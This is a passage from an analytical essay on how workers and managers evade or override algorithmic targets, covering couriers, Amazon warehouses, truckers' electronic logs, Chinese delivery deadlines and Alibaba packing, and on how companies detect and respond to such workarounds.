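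Interpreting a cluster of workarounds requires a separate estimate of whether workers could have met the target. Without one, the cluster could simply mean that people avoid unpleasant work. Suppose a route has 60 miles of driving at an average legal speed of 20 miles an hour, and 150 stops of three minutes each. The driving takes 3 hours and the stops take 7.5, so nobody can finish the route properly in a ten-hour shift. If drivers log out of the safety app on this route but not on one that takes nine hours, the target is the likely cause, because drivers who just enjoy speeding would log out on both. The Indian moderator who skipped posts that needed four steps could have handled each of them, but perhaps not all of them within her daily target.

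A pay rise can help to separate a pay dispute from other causes of evasion, but only if the company raises the fixed wage. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the fixed wage does not affect how workers divide their effort. In the courier example, an extra $50 a day in fixed pay would leave speed at 9 and care at 0. If evasion stops after the rise, the workers were probably bargaining or retaliating over money. If it continues, the cause could be an unsafe target or a tempting bonus.

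The company can then remove the bonus for speed while keeping total pay about the same. Any evasion that stops was a response to the bonus, while the rest may be a response to the limit itself. Raising the payment per delivery would make the result harder to interpret because it makes rushing more profitable. The model also leaves out dismissal. Better-paid workers have more to lose if they are caught, so evasion might fall after a raise even though the target is just as dangerous.

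Agreement among workers is most persuasive when they couldn't have learned the trick from each other. Cheon's interviewees worked in different Amazon warehouses but belonged to the same few online groups, so they could have shared tricks there. Timing can help show whether a trick was copied. A copied trick tends to spread from one post or depot, whereas a software change can lead people in unconnected places to start doing the same thing within days. Even workers with no contact may agree because the same trick benefits them everywhere, so their agreement is more useful when the workaround also has a drawback for them.

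### Workers who cannot resist

The absence of evasion can also be evidence. With the figures used earlier, drivers fail to evade 40% of unsafe limits and 70% of safe ones. An inspector who looks for evasion and finds none should lower their estimate of the chance that a limit is unsafe from 20% to 12.5%. But if drivers are too frightened to evade any limit, safe or unsafe, the estimate should stay at 20%.

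Finding that drivers don't evade a limit can even raise the chance that it is unsafe. If the most dangerous workplaces also have the most vulnerable workers, drivers might evade 10% of the unsafe limits and 20% of the safe ones. Finding no evasion would then raise the chance that a limit is unsafe from 20% to 22%.

Something similar happens with formal safety complaints in the United States. Grittner and Johnson (2020) found that workers generally complain to OSHA more often at more hazardous workplaces, but that the relationship reverses where a larger share of the workforce is Hispanic. They suggest that these workers face high barriers to complaining. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* found that employers' compliance with wage and safety laws explains only a small part of how often workers complain.

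Fear may also make workplaces more dangerous. Grittner and Johnson (2021), in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, found that when American counties joined Secure Communities, an immigration enforcement program, safety complaints fell and injuries rose at workplaces with Hispanic workers. They think the most likely explanation is that employers spent less on safety once workers were less willing to complain. A worker who is afraid to complain may still evade a target in a way that nobody will notice. But the workarounds that reveal the most, such as refusing a route and losing the pay, are also the ones that poorer workers can least afford.

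Acting on the signal can also stop it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019) models an authority that relies on an informant whom the wrongdoer can punish. If the authority acts too readily on the informant's reports, the wrongdoer can work out whom to threaten, and the reports stop. A contractor's drivers face the same risk if Amazon calls the contractor the morning after one of them refuses an unsafe van.

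Workers who can't use tricks may also score worse. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) analyzes two groups, one of which can game a rule more easily. When the institution applying the rule can classify only one group correctly, it wrongly accepts members of the group that can game the rule more easily or wrongly rejects members of the other. Warehouse pickers who don't know how to swap routes are at a similar disadvantage.

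A company that counted only workarounds could send help to the wrong place. Suppose one depot has 40 impossible routes and another has 20, each with one driver, but only a quarter of the drivers at the first feel free to refuse work, while everyone at the second does. The company will see about 10 refusals at the first depot and 20 at the second, even though the first is more dangerous. Dividing the 10 refusals by one quarter would recover the 40 impossible routes, but the company would have to know what share of its drivers felt free to refuse, and frightened drivers may not answer honestly if their employer asks.

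## How companies detect, interpret and answer workarounds

Most evidence about workarounds comes from workers, and companies rarely describe how they respond. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 managers who between them had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The 37 interviews took place between July 2023 and April 2024, with data scientists, machine learning engineers, product managers and public affairs staff among others. The paper divides the managers' reactions into three stages: noticing something odd, framing it (deciding what it is) and acting on it.

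Only nine of the 73 people who accepted a LinkedIn invitation agreed to an interview, and the study found the other eight managers through personal contacts and referrals. Ten of the 17 worked, or had last worked, for the same unnamed company, so the study may describe that platform much better than the nine others it covers. The figures below are what the managers remembered or chose to tell, because they would talk about internal procedures but wouldn't share documents.

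### What shows up in the data

Several managers said they discovered tricks by luck, and one said it could take a week or two to notice a problem. They look for signs such as a courier finishing an implausible number of orders in a short time, a payment nobody can explain, or complaints from several customers about the same courier. At one platform, the software kept giving jobs to the same few couriers, who turned out to have duplicate accounts. Managers noticed some tricks only after enough couriers in a market had adopted them to change the market's overall figures.

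Staff then have to work out what the courier did. To test a suspected false GPS location, one manager checked whether the phone was on Wi-Fi or a mobile network and the strength of the signal from nearby towers. Another would ask the restaurant whether the courier had collected the food in person.

Methods that look for anomalies work best on tricks that cost the company money or distort its figures. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that acts which produce no anomaly may go unnoticed. When a courier finds an address despite a wrong map, the delivery looks ordinary, and the Amazon drivers who drove carefully at first and then logged out of the safety app got good scores. A company that relies on anomalies will therefore learn much more about couriers who take its money than about those who hide a danger.

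### Gaming, fraud or protest

Managers usually began by asking whether their own system was set up badly, mostly to find out where the company was losing money. One recalled that collusion increased whenever the company introduced an incentive scheme, and wondered whether the scheme was rewarding people in a way nobody had anticipated.

If companies couldn't find a fault, they speculated about who might be working together. In one scheme, a courier posed as a customer, ordered a meal from a cooperating restaurant, collected it and then canceled the order. The platform had to pay for the food the restaurant had prepared, and the restaurant gave the courier some of the money.

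Managers then give the behavior one of three labels. The study doesn't assign each label to a single department, but the managers' accounts suggest roughly the following division.

| Label | Typical behavior | Who responds | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | False GPS locations, rented or duplicate accounts, log-offs that trigger higher fees | Engineers and product staff | New app versions, face checks, fee ceilings |
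| Fraud | Fake orders, food collected but never delivered | Fraud and integrity teams, with lawyers | Handover codes, risk scores, warnings and blocks |
| Industrial protest | Strikes, collective log-offs, collective refusal of orders | Public affairs staff and teams that deal with protests | Talks with riders, measures to keep the service running |

Couriers who agree to reject low offers until the fee rises, as the #DeclineNow campaigners did, are both gaming the price and refusing orders collectively. Pricing engineers dealing with this will probably ask how high the software should let an offer go, while public affairs staff are more likely to ask what the couriers want. One manager said that no algorithm could fix strikes, so the company had to understand what was happening. The study quotes nobody saying the same about false GPS locations, although some drivers in Jakarta used them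 to rest when they were sick.

Couriers have some influence over how the company interprets a mass log-off, because announcing it publicly makes it look like a protest. One manager explained that without notice, the company might assume couriers had all left for a competitor that paid more. But an announcement also exposes the organizers, and not everyone can take that risk. The same manager expected strikes in Europe but not in the Middle East, Singapore or Hong Kong, where regulations are strict. If that's right, couriers in those places are more likely to express grievances through tricks, and the company is more likely to treat them as gaming or fraud.

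Managers also consider how much a trick costs. One manager thought a healthy business should have less than 1% fraud. Another remembered that in 2015 and 2016 the company knew about a lot of fraud but nobody cared because the business was growing. Fraud teams still clash with country heads whose targets reward growth.

Amazon has shown similar leniency in its warehouses. Michael Garrigan, a manager in Phoenix until early 2022, said the company was so worried about losing workers that it rolled back the policies managers had to enforce. According to Fortune (2022), managers there joked that it didn't matter what they wrote people up for, because human resources would excuse it. A company may stop enforcing a rule because it needs the workers, so leniency is poor evidence that anyone there thinks the rule is wrong.

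### Fee ceilings and handover codes

The company that employed most of the interviewees capped fees to stop couriers from pushing them up by rejecting orders. A machine learning manager said that no offer could exceed £45 and that after 15 minutes of rejections the platform would tell the customer that no riders were available. The settings could differ between cities.

Dasgupta and colleagues argue that fee ceilings limit what every courier can earn, including those who never rejected an order to raise the price. That is true in principle, but a £45 ceiling is high, and the 15-minute limit on orders would matter far more. When James Farrar kept refusing a Deliveroo job, the offer rose by about 3.5 pence a minute. At that rate, it would have taken more than 18 hours to reach £45, and the offer would have risen by only about 53 pence before the platform gave up on the order. The limits may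 come from a different platform with different pricing, but a time limit like this leaves couriers much less room to bargain by waiting.

The same company had trouble with couriers who marked orders as delivered without delivering them. It introduced a two-digit code that the courier has to get from the customer and enter in the app. A product manager said that using the code more often cut the rate of such cases from about 2% to about 0.2%. The code also makes it harder for customers to falsely claim that their food never arrived, so we can't tell from the drop how many couriers had been stealing.

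Using the code takes couriers time. Suppose a platform requires the code for each of a million deliveries, each code takes ten seconds, and the number of missing orders falls from 20,000 to 2,000. Couriers would spend nearly 2,800 hours on codes, or about nine minutes for each missing order prevented. That is probably worthwhile for the company and its customers, but couriers who earn a fee per delivery get no extra pay for that time unless the company adjusts the fee.

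The fee ceiling and the handover code also use what couriers revealed in different ways. The ceiling limits how far couriers can push up the price but doesn't address why they reject the first offer. The code replaces a weak proxy for delivery, a tap on the courier's screen, with a better one. This is a modest example of capture, because the app now comes closer to measuring what the company always wanted to measure.

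Other countermeasures check who is working and where. The platform introduced regular face recognition checks to catch rented accounts, updated its app to block false GPS locations, and planned to make couriers scan a QR code at the restaurant. These checks also apply to honest couriers. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers who exploit gaps are in effect testing the software for free, because the company finds and closes the gaps. One manager described this as a game of cat and mouse in which couriers keep coming up with new strategies.

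### Warnings and blocks

One manager said the platform first tells the courier what it has noticed, then gives a warning, then blocks the account temporarily, and finally blocks it permanently. Another platform blocked couriers for a couple of hours as soon as its software detected something suspicious. Couriers could also lose their incentive pay, which made cheating not worth the risk. The manager responsible said gaming and fraud fell remarkably, but the study gives no figure.

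Immediate blocks are risky when cheating is rare, because the software may flag more honest workers than cheats. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 couriers cheat in a given week, and the software flags 80% of the cheats and 1% of the honest couriers. It will flag 80 cheats and 99 honest couriers. A warning that invites a reply would let many of those 99 explain themselves before they lose work, although it would also let the cheats carry on for longer. Glovo's faulty face check in Italy is a real example of the risk from immediate blocks.

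The managers still gave good reasons for acting. When a courier marks food as delivered and keeps it, the company has to refund the customer's whole order. Gaming can also take work away from other couriers, which a public affairs manager gave as the reason the company took it seriously. A platform that ignored every trick in the hope of learning from it would be unfair to the couriers who didn't use any.

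### How platforms handle strikes

Platforms treat strikes partly as a technical problem. If too few riders are online, an automatic "circuit breaker" can remove busy restaurants from the app so that customers don't place orders nobody will deliver. One company also stopped releasing new code during strikes, because if a release had crashed the app, the press might have credited the strikers.

A strike's direct cost can be small. One manager estimated that a strike before Valentine's Day lost the company "like 13k" (no currency given) and called the sum peanuts. The manager thought the real risk was to the company's reputation, especially with investors.

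Strikes, unlike tricks, nevertheless led to talks. One operations manager described a special team that meets couriers who are unhappy with their fares, asks what they need and looks for common ground. The public affairs manager said the company was open to talks with unions willing to work constructively with it, and that its approach had matured in the past couple of years. Dasgupta and colleagues infer that collective action may serve couriers better than individual tricks, which tend to bring tighter controls on everyone. That is plausible, but they interviewed no couriers and give no example of a fare that changed after such talks.

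### Amazon's managers override the staffing software

Managers can evade the software too. Amazon has been testing a tool called Full Facility Load Balancing, which suggests moving warehouse workers from overstaffed areas to busier ones. It rechecks staffing about every three minutes, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), and internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so most of the projected saving seems to come from paying for fewer hours of work. Amazon says the figures are inaccurate and come from hypothetical models.

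In July 2026 Business Insider reported, based on internal documents and Slack messages, that Amazon warehouse managers were overriding the recommendations and asking engineers to switch off the controls. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), an account on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes one exchange soon after Amazon first tested enforcement. A manager asked for enforcement to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to disable it temporarily.

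The managers had several complaints:

- The software overreacted to brief dips in package volume and recommended staffing cuts.
- It pulled people out of urgent areas and sometimes stopped managers from reassigning idle workers.
- Workers couldn't take new tasks while different systems synchronized.
- Packages kept circling through the building instead of going through the first time.

If these complaints are accurate, most of them describe system failures, since Amazon wants neither idle workers nor circling packages. But a manager who answers for one area also has a reason to keep staff there even when the rest of the building needs them more. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, managers tended to override the software when it might leave their own area short-staffed. Amazon's documents acknowledged that some sites kept too many staff, edited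 time records to hide hours and exploited loopholes.

In one complaint, a manager asked whether the software understood that Henry, who is 6 foot 3 and weighs 250 pounds, was much better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67 and under five feet tall. If a manager who knows both workers overrides the software, the override alone can't show whether the manager is sparing Henrietta a job that would hurt her or writing her off because of her age and size.

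Amazon's planning staff saw the overrides mainly as an obstacle. They wrote that good recommendations were not enough on their own, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model. They also argued that without enforcement nobody could properly measure the algorithm's accuracy. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes one planning document as concluding that "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026."

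Amazon said the premise of the story was wrong. It said that it was testing the tools at a small number of American sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the quotations came from an early planning document that didn't reflect the current system. According to the company, the Slack channel included only a few managers and was meant to collect constructive feedback on the pilot. Amazon also said it would adjust the software in response to tests and employees' comments before any wider rollout.

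### Does measuring accuracy require enforcement?

Amazon's planners had a valid concern. If managers carry out only some of the recommendations, the company sees the results of those and has to guess what the others would have done. The table shows how this can affect the figures. It assumes that the software recommends 100 moves, 70 good and 30 bad, and that each good move saves $100 while each bad one costs $200.

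| What happens to the recommendations | Moves carried out | Share of those that were good | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software enforces all of them | 70 good, 30 bad | 70% | $1,000 |
| Managers block most of the bad ones | 63 good, 3 bad | 95% | $5,700 |
| Managers block half of them at random, to keep staff | 35 good, 15 bad | 70% | $500 |

Overrides can distort measurements of the software's accuracy. When managers block mostly bad moves, the software appears to be right 95% of the time, although its true accuracy is 70%. Enforcement would reveal the true figure, but it would also cut the saving from $5,700 to $1,000. If every building were under enforcement, nobody would see what the managers could have achieved.

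Enforcement does pay off against managers who block moves just to keep their staff, though it gains only $500 here. Amazon needs to know which kind of manager it has, but the number of overrides is a poor guide. In the table, careful managers override 34 recommendations and the others override 50, but careful managers would override more if their software were worse.

A better test would enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and let managers decide on the rest. Amazon could then compare labor hours, late packages and injuries. The whole building should switch together, because moving a worker helps one area but hurts another. The hours should come from badge records, since some managers edit the time records. A few weeks at the pilot sites might be enough to detect a large difference, and Amazon would still see the managers' decisions on half of the shifts.

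Amazon could check some of the complaints without an experiment. Package data would show whether a dip in volume lasted long enough to justify moving people, and whether packages circled the building more often after staff moved. Managers could also record a reason for each override. Some managers would invent one, but Amazon could check many of the reasons against its records.

Amazon built an earlier staffing tool with more help from the people who did the work. According to BloombergQuint, from about 2014 the company flew warehouse staff who planned shifts on spreadsheets to Seattle, where software engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. At first the program recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another, an obvious mistake because nobody could do it. But a recommendation to move three people away from a conveyor that is about to get busy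 looks reasonable on a screen, and a manager's refusal may be the only early sign that it's wrong.

The pilot let managers refuse, and the product manager who switched off enforcement within minutes was responding to them. Amazon's measure of success could undermine this, because it included reducing how often managers intervene in staffing. As a proxy, that number has much the same weakness as the pick rate. It falls if the software improves, but it also falls if managers give up or Amazon removes the override.

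### Complaints as a sign of union risk

Companies can also learn about faults by asking workers directly. Amazon's warehouse staff can comment on their work through an internal feedback system called Voice of the Associate. In *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity*, Sagan (2026) reported that, according to training documents for Canadian managers, Amazon also tracked negative messages on this system, along with Reddit forums and union card campaigns, as possible signs of organizing.

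The documents came out of a dispute between Amazon and Unifor, the union that represents workers at Amazon's warehouse in Delta, British Columbia. In May 2026 the province's labor board ruled that Unifor couldn't use the documents in its cases because its original complaints hadn't mentioned manager training. Amazon said that it had followed the law and that employers may talk openly about unions.

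Amazon rates this risk with a framework called Atlas, which gives each site a "Labor Continuity Score" from 100 to 900 and sorts sites into five tiers. A lower score means a higher risk. According to Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026), two British warehouses and 14 in the United States and Canada were in the highest-risk tier, and managers could use the ratings to help decide on staffing and resources.

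The spreadsheets, based on data from 2024, also list workers' complaints at each site. *Amazon’s Organizing Map* (Press, 2026) reports that workers at a warehouse in Rock Tavern, New York, complained of lacking harnesses, scanners and batteries. Workers in Portland complained about the women's restrooms, and those in Riverside, California, about the rates for stowing and picking. Riverside had a score of 223, the lowest of any site in the second tier, and has since had three walkouts.

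A list of warehouses where workers object to the pick rate would be an excellent starting point for an engineer looking for bad targets. Amazon's managers evidently had this information, at least in summary. The published accounts don't show whether it reached anyone who could change the rate, or what that person did. Even good evidence might not have led to a change, since the Senate HELP Committee found that senior managers had already rejected their own researchers' advice to ease discipline for slow work.

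Amazon denies that it uses Atlas to counter union activity. It says the scores cover whole buildings, that it doesn't track individual employees' opinions or union membership, and that Atlas helps it see where workers need support and address the issues they raise. A building-wide score is less threatening than a file on each person, and using complaints to find troubled sites is reasonable if someone then fixes the problems. The training also told managers not to threaten, interrogate or spy on workers.

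But the same training asked managers to identify "informal leaders", employees who influence their colleagues, and to talk to them often in the hope that they would volunteer useful information. During the union drive in Delta, Amazon sent in a response team and called absent workers, describing the calls as "wellness checks". According to press reports, the labor board later found that the calls were meant to tell employees about the organizing drive. Workers who received such calls may reasonably wonder about the purpose of later friendly questions.

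This gives workers a reason to keep quiet even if Amazon never punishes anybody for a comment. Suppose a picker thinks a complaint about the rate has a 10% chance of producing a change worth $200 to her, so complaining is worth $20 to her on average. If she believes it also carries a 1% chance of losing her job, and that job is worth $5,000 more to her than her next-best option, the expected loss is $50 and she won't write the complaint. Amazon then doesn't receive it, even if her belief is wrong.

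Nobody seems to have measured whether workers now write fewer comments. The documents became public only in 2026, though some workers had already suspected Cheon of working for Amazon. Amazon's analysis found mostly negative comments in every region it tracked over three months. Many workers were therefore still willing to complain when Amazon gathered the data. In 60% of North American regions, the leading topic was treatment by process assistants, the hourly workers who help supervise their colleagues.

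Publicity could also lead some workers to complain more. If a low score brings attention and better equipment, a union campaign has a reason to encourage as many negative comments as possible, even about minor problems. Amazon would then find it harder to tell whether a low score reflected a dangerous pick rate or an effective campaign.

According to the training material, a higher score is also better for the leaders who run the warehouses. If negative comments lower the score, a site leader can raise it by replacing the missing scanners or by discouraging workers from mentioning them.

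## What happened when deviations were blocked, copied or designed for

An organization that finds people departing from a system's instructions can block the departures, copy them or redesign the system to allow for them. Researchers have measured the results in several industries, but they rarely measured the same things. The best evidence on blocking comes from American trucking, where drivers were evading limits set by the government.

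### Truckers' false logbooks

An American truck driver may drive for at most 11 hours in a shift, must finish driving within 14 hours of coming on duty, and must then take 10 hours off. These rules use hours as a proxy for alertness. Many drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. From December 18, 2017, the federal government required nearly all trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which records driving time automatically.

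The government expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. In a federal study that Heavy Duty Trucking reported on before the mandate, trucks with the devices had an 11.7% lower crash rate than trucks without them. But the study covered only 11 carriers, most of them large, and carriers that install the devices before they have to may be more careful anyway.

In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested what happened when truck monitoring devices became mandatory for everyone. They used data on four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash from January 2017 to the start of September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. They compared small carriers with eight large carriers that had installed the devices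 years earlier, for which the mandate changed little. If other factors, such as a harsh winter or busier roads, affected both groups equally, subtracting the large carriers' change from the small carriers' change would leave the effect of the mandate.

The MH&L News article *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* includes some of the three researchers' raw figures. An owner-operator is a driver who owns the truck.

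| Change from 2017 to 2018 | Independent owner-operators | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections that found a deliberate hours violation | Down from 10.6% to 6.0% | Practically unchanged |
| Unsafe driving violations per week | Up 43%, from 248 to 356 | Up 6.5% |
| Crashes per week | Up 11.6% | Slightly down (not statistically significant) |

In the full analysis, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Small firms' crashes did not fall relative to those of large firms. Elking (2022) separately found that the mandate did not reduce road deaths.

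Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", meaning that drivers broke fewer of the rules the devices monitor and more of the rules they don't. Suppose a driver comes on duty at 6 a.m. and must stop driving by 8 p.m., even if a warehouse keeps the truck waiting for four hours. The driver could have written a later start in a paper log, but with a device, only 9.5 hours of driving remain after a half-hour break. A 600-mile trip takes about 11 hours at 55 miles an hour, so the driver would have to average 63. Most drivers in this part of the industry are paid according to how much they haul, and the mandate didn't change that.

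The evidence for displacement is fairly strong, because unsafe driving rose most among the carriers that the devices affected most. The evidence that crashes rose is weaker. Small carriers might have driven more in 2018, and the researchers controlled only for national shipment volumes and the number of registered carriers, neither of which measures each truck's mileage. Balthrop said in the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* that the rise in unsafe driving had likely caused more accidents. The paper says only that crashes "may have increased", which is the safer reading.

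Some drivers stopped working for themselves. In *Property Rights Restrictions and Self-Employed Workers*, Holzhacker, Loch and colleagues (2025) compared self-employed truckers who had to install devices with exempt ones, a closer match than eight very large companies. Major hours violations fell here too, but the affected drivers also worked less and more often became subcontractors or left the industry.

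### How the hours rules changed

False logs had hidden how badly the rules fitted some trips. In February 2018, two months after the mandate began, an association of owner-operators asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration to let drivers pause the 14-hour clock for up to three hours. It also wanted to abolish a compulsory 30-minute break, which it said often made drivers stop when they weren't tired.

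In *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020), FMCSA acknowledged that better compliance had prompted requests for flexibility, and it loosened several rules. Drivers could now count time spent loading as their required break. They got up to two more hours to finish if they met bad weather, and if they split their rest into two periods, neither had to count against the 14-hour limit. The agency expected the changes to save carriers about $277 million a year without affecting safety.

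This was a form of capture, but the information came mostly from official complaints rather than from the drivers' evasion. Blocking the evasion made the burden of the rules obvious, and drivers and their associations then complained. Truckers could do this because they had lobbying groups and a regulator obliged to consider public comments, both of which couriers usually lack when an app closes a loophole.

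FMCSA left out the pause because many commenters feared that carriers and warehouses would, for their own convenience, press drivers to use it. It planned a trial in 2020 but never started it. FMCSA proposed a new trial in *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2025) and suggested that a pause might reduce the pressure to speed. According to FMCSA (2026), nine drivers tested the procedures between May and July 2026, and another nine tested a more flexible way of splitting rest. The full trials will begin in 2027 with 256 drivers each.

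In the proposed trial of the pause, each driver would spend one month under the current rules and three with the pause. The agency plans to measure sleep, alertness and crashes. The trial could show whether drivers are less tired, but it is probably too small to show whether they crash less. The 256 drivers would spend a combined 64 years driving with the pause, so if a trucker had a serious crash once every 20 years, the group would have about three in that time.

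False logs have returned in electronic form. Transport Topics' *CVSA to Enforce New ELD‑Tampering Out‑of‑Service Rule April 1* describes electronic logging devices whose makers can rewrite the data on request, even during a roadside inspection. In one case, the log showed a driver off duty in Arizona when a fuel receipt showed the driver was in Missouri. Someone had shifted the records by three days, and almost 21 hours of driving were missing. An inspection specialist said carriers sometimes force drivers to take part, and that drivers often report working 19 hours a day or more.

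Since April 2026, inspectors who find such tampering have been able to take the driver off the road for ten hours. FMCSA revoked 38 device models in 2025 and another 27 in early 2026, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026). Scott and colleagues' data end less than nine months after the mandate began, so the improvement they found in compliance may not have lasted for every kind of carrier.

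### Delivery times in China

Copying what workers do can go wrong if the software learns how fast they were but not how they managed it. The best-known example is food delivery in China, where Meituan and Ele.me set a time limit for each order.

In September 2020 the state-owned magazine Renwu published an investigation called "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System". It took the magazine's journalists six months, according to Chuang (2020), which translated it into English. The main finding, as summarized by Carnegie Endowment (2022), was that riders were speeding and running red lights because the time limits were unrealistic and the fines for lateness were heavy. Their faster deliveries reportedly led the software to estimate that shorter times were feasible.

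To illustrate the ratchet effect, suppose a lawful trip takes 30 minutes and running red lights cuts it to 24. Each month, the software sets the time limit at the previous month's average plus two minutes.

| Month | Time limit | What riders do | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 minutes | All ride lawfully | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 32 minutes | Half run red lights to fit in more orders | 27 minutes |
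| 3 | 29 minutes | All run red lights, because a lawful trip is now late | 24 minutes |
| 4 | 26 minutes | All run red lights | 24 minutes |

Every order arrives on time in all four months, so a manager who looked only at lateness would see nothing wrong. The time limit falls without anyone deciding to tighten it, whereas in the machine shop where Donald Roy worked, somebody had to decide to time a job again. Because some riders started breaking the law to earn a little extra, every rider now has to break it.

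The companies could keep the time limits from tightening by calculating them from lawful travel times, or by excluding trips on which the rider sped. Speeding shows up in location data, but running a red light is harder to detect. A company would also need to count the riders who quit because they couldn't keep up, since their slower trips disappear from the records.

The real limits did get shorter. Beijing Review reported that delivery times fell by ten minutes over three years and credited "all-around inputs". Some of that could have come from better routes, more riders or faster kitchens, so the fall alone doesn't prove a ratchet. To separate the causes, an investigator would need the companies' formulas and a sample of trips with data on speeds and traffic signals.

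The accident figures have a similar weakness. Food and parcel couriers in Shanghai were involved in 325 road accidents in the first half of 2019, with five deaths, according to Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020). Meituan and Ele.me riders each accounted for about a third of the accidents. Without the number of trips, these figures can't show whether riding had become more dangerous. They do show that the work was dangerous, and Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said shrinking time limits encouraged riders to speed.

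Customers got their food sooner and the platforms could sell a faster service, while riders and other road users bore the risk. Beijing Review argued that riders benefit too, because slower delivery would cut their wages. This could be true for riders who earn a fee per order, but the argument supports raising the fee as much as keeping the time limit.

Both companies eased their deadlines within days of the investigation, Caixin Global reported. But the pressure continued, and more than a year later Seow and Zhang (2021) wrote that shorter delivery times had caused more accidents and that the authorities had told China's internet regulator to examine how technology companies use algorithms. The Carnegie Endowment connects the public outcry to China's 2022 algorithm rules, which require platforms that manage workers through algorithms to protect those workers' rights to pay and rest. This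 requirement gives officials a reason to ask about time limits, but they would still have to check whether the limits are based on lawful trips.

### Amazon drivers' routes

Amazon tried to copy the order in which experienced drivers make their stops. Route-planning software looks for an efficient sequence, but these drivers often change it because they know things the map leaves out, such as where a van can park. In 2021 Amazon and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a competition to build software that would plan routes as those drivers do. The competition offered $175,000 in prizes and attracted 2,285 participants, according to the University of Waterloo's *Just Passing Through*.

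*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) describes the data, which came from 9,184 routes of 50 to 250 stops that Amazon drivers completed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. For the training routes, teams received the planned stops, the parcels, customers' preferred delivery times, the sequence the driver actually followed and a grade for that sequence's quality.

The grades matter because a deviation isn't necessarily an improvement. A driver may visit a street out of order because parking is easier then, or because they missed it the first time. A model that learns equally from both will reproduce the mistakes. But the grade is a proxy, and if it mostly rewards speed, the software will learn from the fastest drivers, including those who rushed or skipped breaks.

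Copying the order of a driver's stops is still less dangerous than copying the driver's times. If the driver sped between two stops, a careful driver can follow the same order without speeding, but a time limit learned from that trip would push other drivers to speed too.

The competition improved software's ability to imitate experienced drivers. Because it used past routes, it couldn't show whether the software's routes would save time, prevent accidents or make the job easier. Drivers might have benefited from routes that needed fewer corrections, but they could have lost some of that benefit if Amazon had responded by adding stops. A road test would have to hold the number of stops constant to measure the effect of the routes themselves.

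### Bigger boxes at Alibaba

The strongest evidence for designing around deviations comes from warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Packers there followed software instructions on which box to use and how to arrange the items to minimize wasted space. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. About three-quarters of the changes were to a larger box, and packing took roughly 50% longer, according to slides by Imdahl on the study.

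Sun and colleagues describe two kinds of deviation. Some packers had information that the software lacked and found a better solution. Others couldn't or didn't want to follow complicated packing instructions exactly. Both might end up using the same larger box, but they suggest different fixes. A packer who knows that a coat won't fold as small as the software assumes is correcting its data. One who gives up on fitting nine awkward objects together shows that the plan takes too long, even if it's geometrically correct.

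The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would probably move to a larger box, and the new software prescribed a larger box for those packages from the start. Suppose a small box costs 10 cents and a large one 11 cents, and a packer who tries the small box and then switches to the large one wastes 20 seconds, worth 4 cents. If the packer switches with probability *p*, prescribing the small box costs 10 + 5*p* cents on average, so the software should prescribe the large box when *p* is above 20%.

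Alibaba tested this by randomly assigning orders to the old or the new software. Among the targeted packages, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. An abstract of the same study, listed under Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), gives slightly different switching rates, 30.1% and 24.5%, and describes an experiment covering 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018.

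The software for each order was chosen at random, so the difference is much easier to attribute to the new software than a change over time would be. The improvement was modest, though. Workers still switched boxes for nearly a quarter of the targeted packages, and the 4.5% applies only to those packages.

Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, because the time saved is worth more than the extra cardboard. This counts as capture because the old software minimized empty space, a poor proxy for the cost of packing an order, and the workers' behavior helped correct it.

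Alibaba gained most directly. Workers probably had fewer frustrating packages, but the main results concern speed and box choice, so they don't show whether the job became less tiring. If managers raised the hourly target to match the faster packing, workers would have to handle more packages and could lose the benefit. Some customers would also receive larger boxes than necessary, which uses more material.

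### Blocking the worst price changes

Redesigning a system around every deviation would be a mistake if many deviations were bad decisions. Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, tested this possibility in its pricing. Its software sets a discount for each product in each country to maximize profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who specialize in part of the range, can override it with a larger discount.

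Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two experiments on these overrides. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando. They ranked the overrides by how the company's forecast of profit margin at the human price compared with its forecast at the software's price. They then took the worst half, covering 32,897 products in 12 countries, and randomly blocked the overrides for some groups of products for 15 days. The category managers didn't know about the experiment.

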